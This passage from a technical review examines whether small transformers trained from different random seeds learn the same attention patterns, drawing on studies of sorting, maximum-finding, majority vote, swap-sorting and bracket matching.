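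*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) also concerns models that output the whole sorted list at once. The researchers wrote a sorting program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The program needed two layers with one head each. They then trained transformers on the same task. The best of four reached 99.96 percent accuracy, but its attention didn't match the program's.

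The causal model with repeats did worst, which surprised Qi and Zhong because its task looks easier. Its lists always had ten numbers, and it could use the numbers it had already written. The next-larger pattern fails when the next number may equal the current one. A model can fix this by counting. It moves on to a larger number only if the list has at least as many larger entries as places left to fill. In the list 5, 2, 5, once the model has written 2, there are two larger entries and two places left, so it writes 5. Then there are no larger entries and one place left, so it writes 5 again.

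The trained model seemed to combine this repaired rule with the even-attention method, though Qi and Zhong were not certain. Attention was fairly even for numbers from 0 to 4, but part of the next-larger pattern remained for numbers from 5 to 9. The model tended to make errors when switching from one value to the next. For example, given six 8s and four 9s, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s.

Two observations support this reading. The next-larger pattern appeared early in training, and the model then moved only part of the way towards even attention. When Qi and Zhong trained a version whose query didn't depend on the current number, which rules out the next-larger pattern, the loss fell to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100 percent. So the one-head architecture can solve the task, but unrestricted training settled on a worse solution. If training can stall partway between two patterns, different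 seeds might stall at different points, but we can't tell whether they do because each experiment trained only one model.

### A second head and the gaps between numbers

Training a model with two heads also determines how the heads divide the work. In the models of Urdshals and Urdshals, this depended mainly on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists. On their standard lists, where the gaps had an average of 4.7 and a variance of 14.7, the heads split the range of numbers between them. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with large gaps until the average and the variance were both 2.2, the model instead developed copy suppression, in which one head copies and the other counteracts it. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly.

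To separate the effect of the gaps' variance from that of their average, they built lists from gaps between 2 and an upper limit and discarded any list that went past 50. Raising the limit from 9 to 27 increased the variance from 4.9 to 11.0, while the average gap stayed between 5.0 and 5.2. With limits up to 11, one head did the sorting and the second almost switched off. Copy suppression appeared with limits from 12 to 19, and the heads divided the range between them with limits of 21 or more.

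The average gap and variance don't fully determine the arrangement. Lists of 23 numbers with an average gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.3 led to one-head sorting, but ten-number lists with almost the same figures led to copy suppression. On some training sets, different seeds produced different arrangements, and Urdshals and Urdshals listed the most common one. The arrangement also depended on what the model had learned before. When they continued training a model that divided the range on lists with small gaps, it switched to copy suppression. A model that already used copy suppression kept it when they switched its training to the standard lists.

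A one-head model can't divide the work between heads, so this source of variation disappears. The gaps still affect how steeply the attention scores need to fall. In the worked example, halving the gap between two candidates halves the right one's lead unless the slope doubles. In the two-head models that divided the range, the slope was roughly inversely proportional to the average gap, which varied by a factor of ten. This suggests that the task determines the slope as well as the general shape of the pattern. If this also holds for one head, two runs on the same lists should end with similar slopes.

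### How many runs support the pattern

Few of these findings come with a count of seeds.

| Study | Model | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bagiński and Kolly | One layer, one or more heads | None given in their summary |
| Qi and Zhong | One layer, one head | None given; one model per experiment |
| Urdshals and Urdshals | One layer, one head | None given; one model shown |
| Urdshals and Urdshals | One layer, two heads | Three for the standard set-up |

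In the two-head model, the number of ranges into which the heads divided the vocabulary differed by at most one across the three seeds. Urdshals and Urdshals write that they did not systematically check whether their results depend on the seed, but that they don't expect their main findings to.

If we count each group's one-head model as a single run, three runs agree, which gives the lower bound of 37 percent calculated earlier, or 22 percent if the first model supplied the description. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that all the runs followed the same recipe, and the groups used different ranges of numbers and different normalisation. Those differences strengthen the evidence in one respect, though, because a pattern that depended on a lucky combination of settings would probably not have survived them.

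The three groups' results are not fully independent. Qi and Zhong took their idea from a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. A table of these problems, *Understanding neurons*, lists sorting as a beginner's exercise, with almost the same input format that they used. Urdshals and Urdshals adopted a set-up that Callum McDougall had already interpreted, so they knew what pattern to expect. There may also be some selection bias, since a team whose head learned an unreadable pattern would have had less to write up.

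### A hundred seeds and a spare layer

The largest set of runs comes from *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026). The main models have two layers, each with one attention head followed by a multilayer perceptron. They learned to sort 16 different numbers, a task for which one layer is enough. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models from 100 seeds in each of several conditions and kept the order of the training data fixed, so only the starting weights varied between seeds.

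They then removed the second head from each trained model. Accuracy on whole lists either stayed at 100 percent or dropped to about zero. In the standard condition, with a vocabulary of 128 numbers, 74 percent of the models needed only the first head. In these single-stage models, that head has the next-larger pattern, but its attention is more spread out than in the worked example, with about 3.6 tokens receiving a weight above 0.04. Sometimes the largest weight falls on the wrong number and the model still predicts the right one. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that the perceptrons pick the answer from the few candidates the head supplies. If so, these models have much the same attention pattern as the attention-only models but don't simply copy the most attended number.

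The other 26 percent need both heads. At typical gaps, the first head attends most to the correct number about 86 percent of the time, and the second about 99.5 percent. Both kinds of model therefore attend to the next larger number, and the seed affects whether the second layer helps find it.

The share of models that use both heads depends heavily on the starting weights, the vocabulary size and the embedding size. The starting weights in both layers had a standard deviation of 0.01. Raising it to 0.013 only in the second layer made every model use both heads, while raising it to 0.012 only in the first layer made none do so. Nearly all models were single-stage with a vocabulary of 64 numbers, but most used both heads with 512. Increasing the embedding size had the opposite effect. With a vocabulary of 256 numbers, every successful model used both heads at an embedding size of 32, and none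 did at 80.

The single-stage models also share a weakness, as we would expect if they share a pattern. They fail on shuffled runs of consecutive integers, where every gap is 1 and the right answer has the smallest possible lead. Such lists are extremely rare in training when each list has 16 numbers. With longer training lists, small gaps become more common and the weakness fades. On a fully consecutive list, single-stage models trained on 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 256 got 89 percent of predictions right, and those trained on 64 numbers got all of them right.

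Gatmiry and colleagues also trained one-layer models. Those with one head failed on lists much longer than the training lists, as the single-stage models did, while those with two heads succeeded. All 20 two-head models lost most of their accuracy when either head was removed. In the copy-suppression model of Urdshals and Urdshals, by contrast, one head wasn't needed. The two studies differ in the range of numbers, the length of the lists and the use of perceptrons, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

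All of these models lack position vectors. In preliminary runs that included them, Gatmiry and colleagues saw more complicated algorithms, in which each token attended to itself and the model needed this self-attention for its accuracy, so a sorting task alone doesn't guarantee the next-larger pattern. Qi and Zhong's model had position vectors and still learned the pattern, so position vectors don't always prevent it.

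Even with 100 seeds, the evidence about the attention patterns is less complete than the evidence about which heads a model needs. Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second head from every model, but they illustrate the patterns with one model of each kind and otherwise report averages. Neither they, Qi and Zhong, nor Urdshals and Urdshals report a distance between the attention patterns of two runs. Two heads would both count as having the next-larger pattern even if one put 60 percent of its weight on the nearest larger number and the other put 95 percent there.

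## The case for convergence: many seeds on one task

Most of the sorting studies examined only a few models, so they can't show how often a seed leads to the expected pattern. Three studies of other tasks repeated training many times and measured attention across the runs. The attention patterns agree closely for finding the largest number and taking a majority vote. They agree less closely for sorting by swaps, where the agreement is also harder to interpret.

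### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained one-head models to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had no multilayer perceptron, and their embeddings had 32 dimensions. The answer comes from the last position, so only the last row of the attention pattern matters. Each run trained on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5 percent of the 16.8 million possible ones, and took under an hour on one processor. Over 151 seeds, accuracy on all possible lists averaged 99.92 percent.

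In the first model interpreted, the attention score depended almost entirely on the number receiving the attention and rose steadily with that number's size. Which number came last in the list made almost no difference, whereas in list sorting the scores depend on the current number. All rows of such a query-key matrix are nearly the same, so the product of one column and one row should describe it. This held across the seeds. The first singular value was about 7,800 and the second about 13. The column's 64 entries averaged 0.1243, compared with 0.125 for a perfectly constant column of unit length.

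Each increase of 1 in a number added 1.236 to its attention score after dividing by √d, with a standard deviation of 0.056 between runs. Since e^1.236 is about 3.4, a head gives 50 about 3.4 times as much weight as 49. For the list 20, 49, 50, 30, the weights are 0.77 on 50, 0.23 on 49 and almost nothing on the others. The hardest kind of list has three copies of the second-largest number, such as 49, 49, 50, 49, and even there 50 receives 0.53 of the weight.

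The output-value matrix then copies the numbers the head attends to into the output. Its diagonal entries were on average 21.7 higher than the others, so in the first list the output score for 50 is about 12 higher than for 49. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, where the diagonal entry is no longer the largest in its row. This matters little because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists consist entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the position vectors hardly contributed. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

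The paper doesn't report distances between attention patterns, but we can estimate one from the slopes. Two heads whose scores rise by 1.18 and 1.292 per step, one standard deviation below and above the average, would give 50 weights of 0.76 and 0.78 on the list 20, 49, 50, 30. The squared distance between their attention patterns would be about 0.0008, compared with an average of 0.30 for two random rows of four weights. The slope also varied more within a model than between models. In the model the paper studies most closely, the slope's standard deviation over pairs of numbers was 0.13.

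The standard deviation rules out a large exception among the 151 runs, which the average alone could hide. In any set of 151 values, none can be more than √150, or about 12.2, standard deviations from the mean. Every run's average slope must therefore be between about 0.5 and 2, so all 151 heads attend more to larger numbers. That agreement gives the lower bound of 98 percent calculated earlier. Gross and colleagues also plotted the matrices of the runs with the most extreme values of several statistics and saw little variation.

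The task doesn't require this pattern. The even-attention method that Qi and Zhong found in one of their sorting models can also pick out the largest of four numbers, using their formula for the last place. That method needs a particular 64-by-64 output-value matrix, which a head with 32-number keys and values can only approximate, so it may be harder to learn. Still, a head could have relied more on the output-value matrix, and none of the 151 came close to even attention.

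### A proof that applies to every seed

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove how accurate the models are without testing every list. Their proofs combine a program and a theorem. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number, and the theorem states that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. They prove the theorem once and run the program on each model.

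A proof of this form is valid for a new seed, but its bound may be too close to zero to be useful if the head uses a different mechanism from the one the program was written for. Similar bounds across seeds are therefore evidence that the same explanation fits all the runs, provided the proof depends on that explanation.

Some of the proofs depend on the attention pattern much more than others. The longest one tests all 16.8 million lists and would work for any model. The next one tests only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that gets all the simplified versions of a list right must also get the full list right. This proof takes about four million times less computation and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent on average, but it is weak evidence for a shared attention pattern because it assumes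 almost nothing about which numbers the head attends to most.

The shorter proofs do use the preference for large numbers. They group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume that each shifts the prediction as far in the wrong direction as any of them could. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, a wrong number with all the attention could typically shift the prediction by about 43 in the wrong direction. A number one step below the largest gets less attention, which reduces the shift to about 13. The shift falls to 1.1 at three steps below and 0.3 at four. Copying usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7, so the proofs can ignore the differences between distant numbers. If the head attended evenly, this grouping would make the bound useless.

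Gross and colleagues repeated the exercise with longer lists and a larger vocabulary, training 151 models for each setting. The table gives means and standard deviations in percent. The accuracies for lists of more than four numbers are estimates from samples.

| List length | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Bound from three-number lists | Bound from grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 99.92 ± 0.15 | 95.3 ± 0.9 | 70.2 ± 3.3 |
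| 5 | 64 | 99.90 ± 0.18 | 94.1 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 3.1 |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88 ± 0.13 | 91.4 ± 2.1 | 67.4 ± 2.8 |
| 10 | 128 | 99.72 ± 0.31 | 88.2 ± 1.2 | 62.2 ± 3.1 |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5 ± 1.5 | 88.4 ± 4.0 | 56.1 ± 4.3 |

The bounds in the last column are far below the true accuracy but vary by only a few percentage points between seeds. Most of the shortfall comes from the proof method. For lists of four numbers, removing one algebraic refinement lowers the grouping bound from 70.2 to 34.9 percent for the same models.

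Unexplained noise in the weights is the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The query-key matrix is only approximately one column times one row. Once Gross and colleagues had removed the main structure from the matrices that produce it, the remainder changed the difference between two scores in the same row by at most about 2. An error of 2 is harmless, because a difference of 1 between two numbers changes these scores by about 7 (before the division by √d). But to measure the error, they had to multiply the matrices out, which is the compute-intensive step that a short proof tries to avoid.

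A proof that skips this multiplication has to allow for the small errors in each matrix combining in the worst possible way. One method of combining them gave a limit of 47, or nearly seven steps. A method that needs less computation gave 2,670, although the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440. A better way of combining the errors, still without the full multiplication, gave an accuracy bound of about 32 percent for four numbers.

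The noise wasn't entirely random. In the closely studied model, the largest difference was 1.85, compared with about 1.31 for random matrices with the same distribution of entries. The errors were bigger for large numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect this is because a large maximum is usually much larger than the second-largest number, so errors there reduce accuracy less. Qi and Zhong's sorting model had a similar flaw at rare gaps.

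The runs all gave more attention to larger numbers, but with different amounts of unexplained variation around that pattern. For one type of proof, the bound was tighter in runs where the first singular value was larger relative to the second, and this ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound.

### Majority vote

In a majority task, the model decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) construct a simple solution by hand. They set all the query and key weights to zero, so every token attends equally to all tokens. The head then computes the share of 1s, and a classifier checks whether that share is above one half.

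Elimadi's blog post *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY* compares this textbook solution with what models learn in training. The one-head models used the single-number embeddings described earlier, averaged the head's output over all positions, and passed the result to a linear classifier. Each run trained on 1,000 strings of length 11. For all ten seeds, the attention scores ended near +0.55 for tokens of the same value and −0.55 for tokens of different values. The gap Δ was about 1.10, compared with 0 in the textbook solution.

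With these scores, each token gives e^1.10, or about three, times as much weight to a token of its own value as to one of the other value. Take a string with six 1s and five 0s:

| Rows | Number of rows | Total weight on 1s in each row |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of 1s | 6 | 0.783 |
| Rows of 0s | 5 | 0.285 |
| Average over all rows | 11 | 0.557 |

Uniform attention would put 6/11, or 0.545, on the 1s in every row. The two attention patterns look very different, but the classifier receives only the average, and the averages differ by 0.012, so both heads would answer correctly.

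Even so, this small difference may explain why the runs agree. The learned average is 0.057 above one half, and the uniform one is only 0.045 above it, so the learned pattern makes a narrow majority about 25 percent easier to detect. If p is the share of 1s and r = e^Δ, the average weight on 1s is

m = p · pr / (pr + 1 − p) + (1 − p) · p / (p + (1 − p)r)

Close to a tie, m moves away from one half faster than p does, by the factor

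1 + u − u², where u = (r − 1)/(r + 1)

With uniform attention, r = 1 and the factor is 1. The factor reaches its maximum of 1.25 at r = 3, where the gap is ln 3, or 1.099. Even if the 0s and the 1s could have different gaps, ln 3 would still be best for both. Single-number embeddings can only produce this gap with scores of +0.549 and −0.549, and the ten runs ended almost exactly there.

Elimadi left the value 1.10 unexplained. The calculation shows that uniform attention isn't the best choice for narrow majorities and that there is a single best gap for every seed to approach, but it doesn't prove that training must reach that value.

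Saturated attention removes this optimum because only the highest-scoring positions receive any weight. If every token attends only to tokens of its own value, the average weight on 1s is exactly p, however large the gap is. The gaps of the successful runs therefore varied widely, from 0.09 to 13.47. Half of the runs failed with odd-length strings, and six of ten failed with even-length strings. The shorter version of *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY* on the forum LessWrong reports that about nine in ten runs succeeded with 10,000 to 30,000 training strings.

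The run with a gap of 0.09 had an attention pattern close to all-or-nothing, as far from uniform as in the other runs, although Elimadi singles it out as the only one near the textbook solution. Its scores are nearly equal, but saturated attention gives all the weight to the higher score, however small the lead. Any successful saturated run with a positive gap must have this same pattern, because if the 0s and the 1s all attended to the same value, the model would give the same answer for every mixed string. The seeds here therefore agree on the attention pattern even though their scores vary widely.

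The agreement between softmax runs depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. With the Adam optimiser and single-number embeddings, all ten seeds were perfectly accurate on strings of length 301. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy was at chance. Wider embeddings brought it to about 95 percent at best. (The post sometimes credits the perfect result to AdamW, a variant of Adam, while the LessWrong version treats the two as separate optimisers that do equally well at small widths.)

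Width had the opposite effect on AdamW. All seeds reached perfect accuracy up to an embedding size of 52, but three of ten fell close to chance at 512, and six of ten failed at 1,024. Elimadi gives the attention scores only for single-number embeddings, and accuracy alone can't show whether the wider models that succeeded have the same pattern.

Ties in the training data also reduced accuracy. A string of even length can be a tie, with as many 1s as 0s, and Elimadi labelled ties 0. Models trained on random even-length strings, about 22 percent of them ties, reached 70.9 percent accuracy on strings of length 100. Models trained without ties reached 95.8 percent, whether or not the two labels were equally common. Models trained with 30 percent ties and equally common labels reached 54.5 percent.

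Elimadi concludes that ties stop the attention pattern from forming. But the post also describes the softmax runs as tightly clustered near a gap of 1.10, apparently for even training lengths as well as odd ones. A shifted classifier threshold would fit both the failures and the clustering. A share of 22 percent ties suggests strings of length 12, where the model has to answer 0 when there are six 1s and 1 when there are seven. The threshold halfway between these is about 54 percent. On strings of length 100, it gives the wrong answer when 51 to 54 of the characters are 1s, as in about 28 percent of random strings. The expected accuracy is therefore 72 percent, close to the 70.9 percent observed. If the threshold did shift, the seeds agreed on the attention pattern even when the models failed, and the error was in the classifier.

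Ties could also explain a surprising result in the post. Models trained on odd-length strings scored 100 percent at length 301 but only 95.5 percent at length 100. About 8 percent of random strings of length 100 are ties, and a string of length 301 can't be a tie. If the test strings included ties, a model with its threshold just below one half would get every tie wrong.

This is an informal post about a very small model, and ten agreeing seeds give a lower bound of only 74 percent on the share of seeds that would agree. Single-number embeddings also allow few attention patterns, which makes the agreement easy to verify but weaker evidence about models with more freedom.

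### Sorting by swaps

The swap-sorting task of Bhalla and colleagues has more than one right answer at most steps. The model receives a shuffled list of six or eight different numbers and selects two neighbours to swap, then repeats this with the new list. It learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for finishing the sort and a penalty of 0.001 for each swap that did not finish it. The tokens had no built-in numerical value, so the model also had to learn their order.

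The study covers 475 trained models, which Bhalla and colleagues call agents. The models differ in embedding size (from 2 to 128), list length and training time, as well as in seed. Bhalla and colleagues report using several seeds but don't give the number for each setting. They also mention models of one or two layers without separating their results, so some of the 475 may have had one head in each of two layers.

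Bhalla and colleagues propose a two-step explanation. The last row of the attention pattern gives larger numbers more weight, and the agent then swaps the neighbours with the largest gap in weight. To test the first step, they used the order agreement defined earlier, which rose with embedding size and levelled off at about 30. Accuracy levelled off at a much smaller size, about 6 for the agents that trained longest on six numbers. To test the second step, they counted how often the chosen swap had the largest gap, or one of the two largest.

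| | Six numbers | Eight numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Order agreement in wide, accurate agents | 87% | 78% |
| Chosen swap has the largest gap | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Chosen swap has one of the two largest gaps | 94.0% | 92.5% |

These percentages should be compared with chance, because an accurate agent always swaps two neighbours that are out of order, and often there are only one or two such pairs. If the weights ranked the numbers perfectly and the agent chose at random among the correct swaps, it would pick the largest gap 45 percent of the time with six numbers and 31 percent with eight. The observed 76 to 77 percent is well above that. For the two largest gaps, the baselines are 82 and 61 percent, so the 94.0 percent observed with six numbers is only 12 points above chance.

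The results for the swap rule also depend on whether Bhalla and colleagues used attention scores or softmax weights, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its formula for the attention weights has no softmax, which makes them scores, but it also describes the last row as containing values between 0 and 1. Order agreement is the same either way, but the largest gap may fall between different numbers. In the list 3, 1, 6, 5, for example, if each number's score equals its value, the largest drop in score is from 3 to 1. After the softmax, the weights are 0.03, 0.00, 0.70 and 0.26, and the largest drop is from 6 to 5. Both swaps are correct, but the rule predicts the first if it uses scores and the second if it uses weights.

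It is also unclear how the study treated the mirrored heads described earlier, which give smaller numbers more weight. The swap rule seems to allow for them. But a perfectly mirrored agent scores 0 on order agreement, and Bhalla and colleagues compare the less accurate agents with a chance level of 50 percent, which suggests that they didn't combine the two directions.

If so, the average of 87 percent means that at most 13 percent of the agents with six numbers could be perfect mirror images, and only if all the others had perfect order. For eight numbers the limit is 22 percent. Most seeds would then have learned the same direction, which would be surprising, because nothing obvious in the task favours that direction. The averages don't show whether a few agents were mirrored and the rest nearly perfect, or whether nearly all of them made a few errors.

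The two agents that Bhalla and colleagues plotted in detail suggest that at least some of the disagreement comes from imperfectly ordered attention weights. In the agent with the fewest inversions, larger numbers received more weight on average. The same was true of an accurate agent chosen at random, but its weights for each number varied much more from list to list, so it often ranked individual lists wrongly. If such an agent relied only on the order of its weights, it would sometimes choose a wrong swap. Giving larger numbers more attention is therefore a common tendency among accurate agents on this task, and the rest of the network has to compensate where the order is wrong.

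## The case against: bracket matching with equal accuracy and different attention

The main evidence against a single attention pattern comes from 40 bracket-matching runs by Wen and colleagues. All the runs reached nearly perfect accuracy, but their attention patterns differed from each other almost as much as random patterns do. Wen and colleagues also proved that the task constrains the attention pattern very little. However, their models had two layers with one head each, and most of the disagreement disappeared when they fixed the first layer's output.

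### The pattern one would expect

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings made from a given number of bracket types. With round and curly brackets, ( { } ) belongs to the language and ( { ) } doesn't. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.

The strings are random, so a model usually can't know whether the next bracket will open or close. But if it closes, its type is certain, because it must match the last unmatched opening bracket. A program would keep track of this with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to leave. For the string ( { }:

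| Position | Bracket | Depth | Last unmatched opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | Position 1 |
| 2 | { | 2 | Position 2 |
| 3 | ( | 3 | Position 3 |
| 4 | ) | 2 | Position 2 |
| 5 | } | 1 | Position 1 |

In a stack-like attention pattern, each position puts nearly all its weight on the position in the last column. Yao and colleagues showed in 2021, with weights set by hand, that two layers with one head each can produce this pattern. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) explains the construction. The first head attends evenly to all tokens so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, so its output is the depth divided by the number of tokens. A perceptron turns this into a separate vector for each depth, and the second head attends to the latest opening bracket with the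 same depth as the current position. At position 5, for example, the depth is 1, so the second head attends to position 1, the latest opening bracket at that depth.

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang had reported stack-like patterns in trained models in 2020, so it was natural to think that training usually produces them.

### Matched pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues considered two-layer models with a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. They worked out which second-layer attention patterns allow optimal predictions on strings of every length.

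Let o and c be the first-layer outputs for an opening bracket and the closing bracket that matches it. Let q₁ and q₂ be the outputs for any two closing brackets that leave something still open. In the notation used earlier, the balance condition is

(q₁ − q₂) W_Q W_Kᵀ (o − c)ᵀ = 0

The attention score for the opening bracket minus the score for its partner must therefore be the same whichever closing bracket is attending. If one closing bracket gives the pair scores of 2 and 1, another can give them 5 and 4, or −3 and −4, but not 5 and 1. The condition doesn't determine which brackets get the highest scores.

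The proof works by inserting matched pairs. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket, and insert the same complete pair into it many times. The correct continuation stays the same, but each copy adds the same vector to the head's output. (In these models, layer normalisation rescales the head's output to a fixed length straight away, so the division in the softmax has no effect.)

Suppose each inserted pair adds (0.1, 0), and the rest of the string adds (0, 1) if the last unmatched bracket is round and (0, −1) if it is curly. Without inserted pairs, the two outputs are 2 apart. With 100 pairs, they are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only 0.2 apart after rescaling. With 1,000 pairs, the distance is 0.02. The perceptron that follows is continuous, so its predictions for the two strings become nearly identical, although the correct closing bracket is round for one and curly for the other.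 For a model to be right at every length, each inserted pair must therefore add exactly zero.

A pair adds zero only if its two value vectors point in opposite directions and the attention weights compensate for any difference in the vectors' lengths. Those lengths don't depend on which bracket is attending, so the ratio of the two weights can't either. A constant ratio of weights means a constant difference between scores, which is the balance condition.

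Wen and colleagues also proved a converse, that attention scores meeting the condition can solve the task if the first-layer outputs for different brackets are linearly independent and the perceptron is large enough. They proved an approximate version of the condition for models that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N. In these models, what a matched pair still contributes must be small compared with the output for a short string, with an upper limit proportional to 1/N.

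### Why uniform attention is enough

If all attention scores are zero, their differences are also zero, so uniform attention meets the balance condition. Wen and colleagues used this to construct a two-layer transformer that attends uniformly in both layers, has no position information and generates correct strings of any length.

The model's first layer counts depth in the same way as the construction of Yao and colleagues, with a start token as a fixed reference. After ( { (, the brackets contribute 3/4 to the average and the start token contributes 1/4. After ( { }, each contributes 1/4. Dividing the brackets' contribution by the start token's gives the depth, which is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Without the start token, a string and the same string written twice would have the same average, so the model couldn't distinguish one opening bracket from two.

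The second layer keeps a separate total for each combination of type and depth. Each opening bracket adds 1 to a total and its partner subtracts 1 from the same total. For the string ( {:

| Total | Contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Round, depth 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Curly, depth 2 | +1 | 1 |
| Round, depth 3 | +1 − 1 | 0 |

Averaging divides all the totals by the same number, so it doesn't change which ones are positive. The current depth is 2, so the perceptron selects the bracket type with a positive total at depth 2, and the model can close the curly bracket. The head hasn't selected anything, and the answer comes from the values and the later computation, as in Qi and Zhong's sorting model with even attention.

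This solution also works in practice. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, accuracy exceeded 99 percent.

The guarantee for strings of any length depends on where layer normalisation is applied. A standard transformer adds the head's output to the direct path before normalising. Under the balance condition, that output shrinks towards zero as the string grows, and the information about unmatched brackets fades with it. Wen and colleagues point out that the condition is therefore not sufficient for arbitrary lengths in this design, although this may not matter for short strings.

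Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about weight matrices instead of attention patterns. They start from a random transformer with four times as many layers as a target model, and somewhat wider ones. With high probability, setting some of its weights to zero is enough to approximate the target. For any chosen weight matrix, two targets with different functions can lead to pruned models in which that matrix is identical, so examining it alone would not reveal which function the model computes. Like the other theorems, this one shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them.

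### Forty seeds with equal accuracy

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer and 50-dimensional embeddings. The training strings had two bracket types, a maximum nesting depth of four and fewer than 28 brackets. When tested on predicting a closing bracket from everything before it, every model was right at least 97 percent of the time.

The table gives the mean attention variation between seeds in the second layer. The main experiments used complete strings, in which every bracket has a partner. An appendix reports the same experiments on prefixes, which can end while brackets are still open.

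| Model | Complete strings | Prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained first layer, position encoding | 2.20 | 11.92 |
| Trained first layer, no position encoding | 2.27 | 14.51 |
| Fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Random patterns | 2.85 | Not given |

On complete strings, a variation of 2.20 over 16 rows is equivalent to moving about a quarter of each row's weight from one position to another. With the minimal first layer, the equivalent is moving about 9 percent.

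A mean can hide groups of runs with the same pattern. For a 16-token string, a head that puts all its weight on one position in each row is at a distance of 12.6 from uniform attention. If 36 of the 40 runs attended uniformly and the other four shared one such pattern, the mean variation would be 2.3, even though most runs had identical attention. The patterns that Wen and colleagues plotted are more varied than this, and most are not stack-like. But without the individual distances, we can't tell whether the 40 runs form a few groups or each learned a different pattern.

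The results for prefixes suggest that the heads fall into groups. Wen and colleagues attribute the variation of 14.51 to the distance between heads that attend more to the current position and heads that attend more to the start of the string. As with the mirrored heads described earlier, a distance this far above the random baseline is a sign that the heads attend selectively but to different positions.

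### How much of the variation comes from the first layer

The most important objection to applying this result to one-head models is that the bracket-matching models have two attention layers. If the first layer's output depends on the seed, the second layer's head may have to adapt to it. Two seeds could then have different second-layer patterns even if training always found the same pattern for a given first-layer output.

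The first layer's attention hardly varied. In separate experiments with a slightly different architecture, Wen and colleagues measured each layer on strings of 19 tokens, for which random patterns had a variation of 3.33. They tried two or three bracket types and maximum depths of four or eight.

| Layer | Lowest variation | Highest variation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Second | 5.1 | 9.3 |
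| Third, in three-layer models | 23.6 | 25.7 |

In the three-layer models, the first layer attended almost uniformly, as expected if it counts depth. A head with uniform attention can still matter to the model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examined a two-layer bracket model with four heads per layer. The head that counted depth had very small query and key weights, which made its attention nearly uniform, yet removing it raised the loss more than removing any other head.

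Agreement on where the first head attends doesn't answer the objection, though, because two first layers with uniform attention can still have different value matrices and perceptrons, and so pass different vectors to the next layer. The variation also increases with each layer, as we would expect if differences in one layer carry over to the next.

The minimal first layer is a better test because it gives the second head the same input in every run. With this layer, the variation dropped from more than 2.2 to 0.24, less than a tenth of the random value. These models are the closest in the study to a one-head model, since only one attention layer is free to vary. They are evidence that different seeds mostly lead to similar attention patterns in that case, even on a task that allows a wide range of patterns. Wen and colleagues suggest that the structural constraints limit the variation. Some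 of the similarity could also come from heads that all stayed close to uniform attention.

The plotted attention patterns still differ between the three versions of the minimal first layer that Wen and colleagues used. One version has a separate entry for every combination of type and depth, another has separate entries for type and for depth, and the third represents depth as an angle. The patterns also differ between the two models mentioned earlier, which had learning rates of 0.01 and 0.003. The learning rate may not be the only difference between those models, because the training notes mention a simplified architecture only for the first. With a fixed first layer, the pattern seems to depend more on the researcher's setup than on the seed.

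### Equal accuracy on short strings

Another objection is that the runs may not compute the same function. An accuracy of 97 percent is less demanding than it sounds. In long strings from the distribution that Wen and colleagues used, about 62 percent of closing brackets come directly after the bracket they close. A model that got these right and guessed between the two bracket types for the rest would be right about 81 percent of the time. A run with 97 percent accuracy can still get about 8 percent of the rest wrong, and two runs needn't make the same mistakes.

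Wen and colleagues tested the models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Errors were larger than on shorter strings, and accuracy was far from perfect. The models had therefore not learned the general rule, so the theorem about perfect predictions at every length doesn't describe them exactly.

For models with a minimal first layer, they also measured the balance violation, which is how far a model departs from the balance condition. It is calculated as the average size of what remains of a matched pair, relative to the output for a short string. Models with a larger violation tended to be less accurate on long strings.

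They then trained models with a penalty for any change in a string's predictions when one to four nested pairs were placed in front of it. This directly applies the proof's idea that a complete pair should have no effect on what follows. The penalty reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on long strings. When the models were trained on prefixes, the violation no longer predicted accuracy on long strings, but the penalty still improved that accuracy.

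These results support the theory, but they don't show whether different seeds lead to the same attention pattern, because Wen and colleagues do not report attention variation for the penalised models. Many attention patterns meet the balance condition, and there is no obvious reason why the penalty would favour one of them. If several penalised runs were accurate on long strings and still had different patterns, that would be much stronger evidence against convergence than the original 40 runs.

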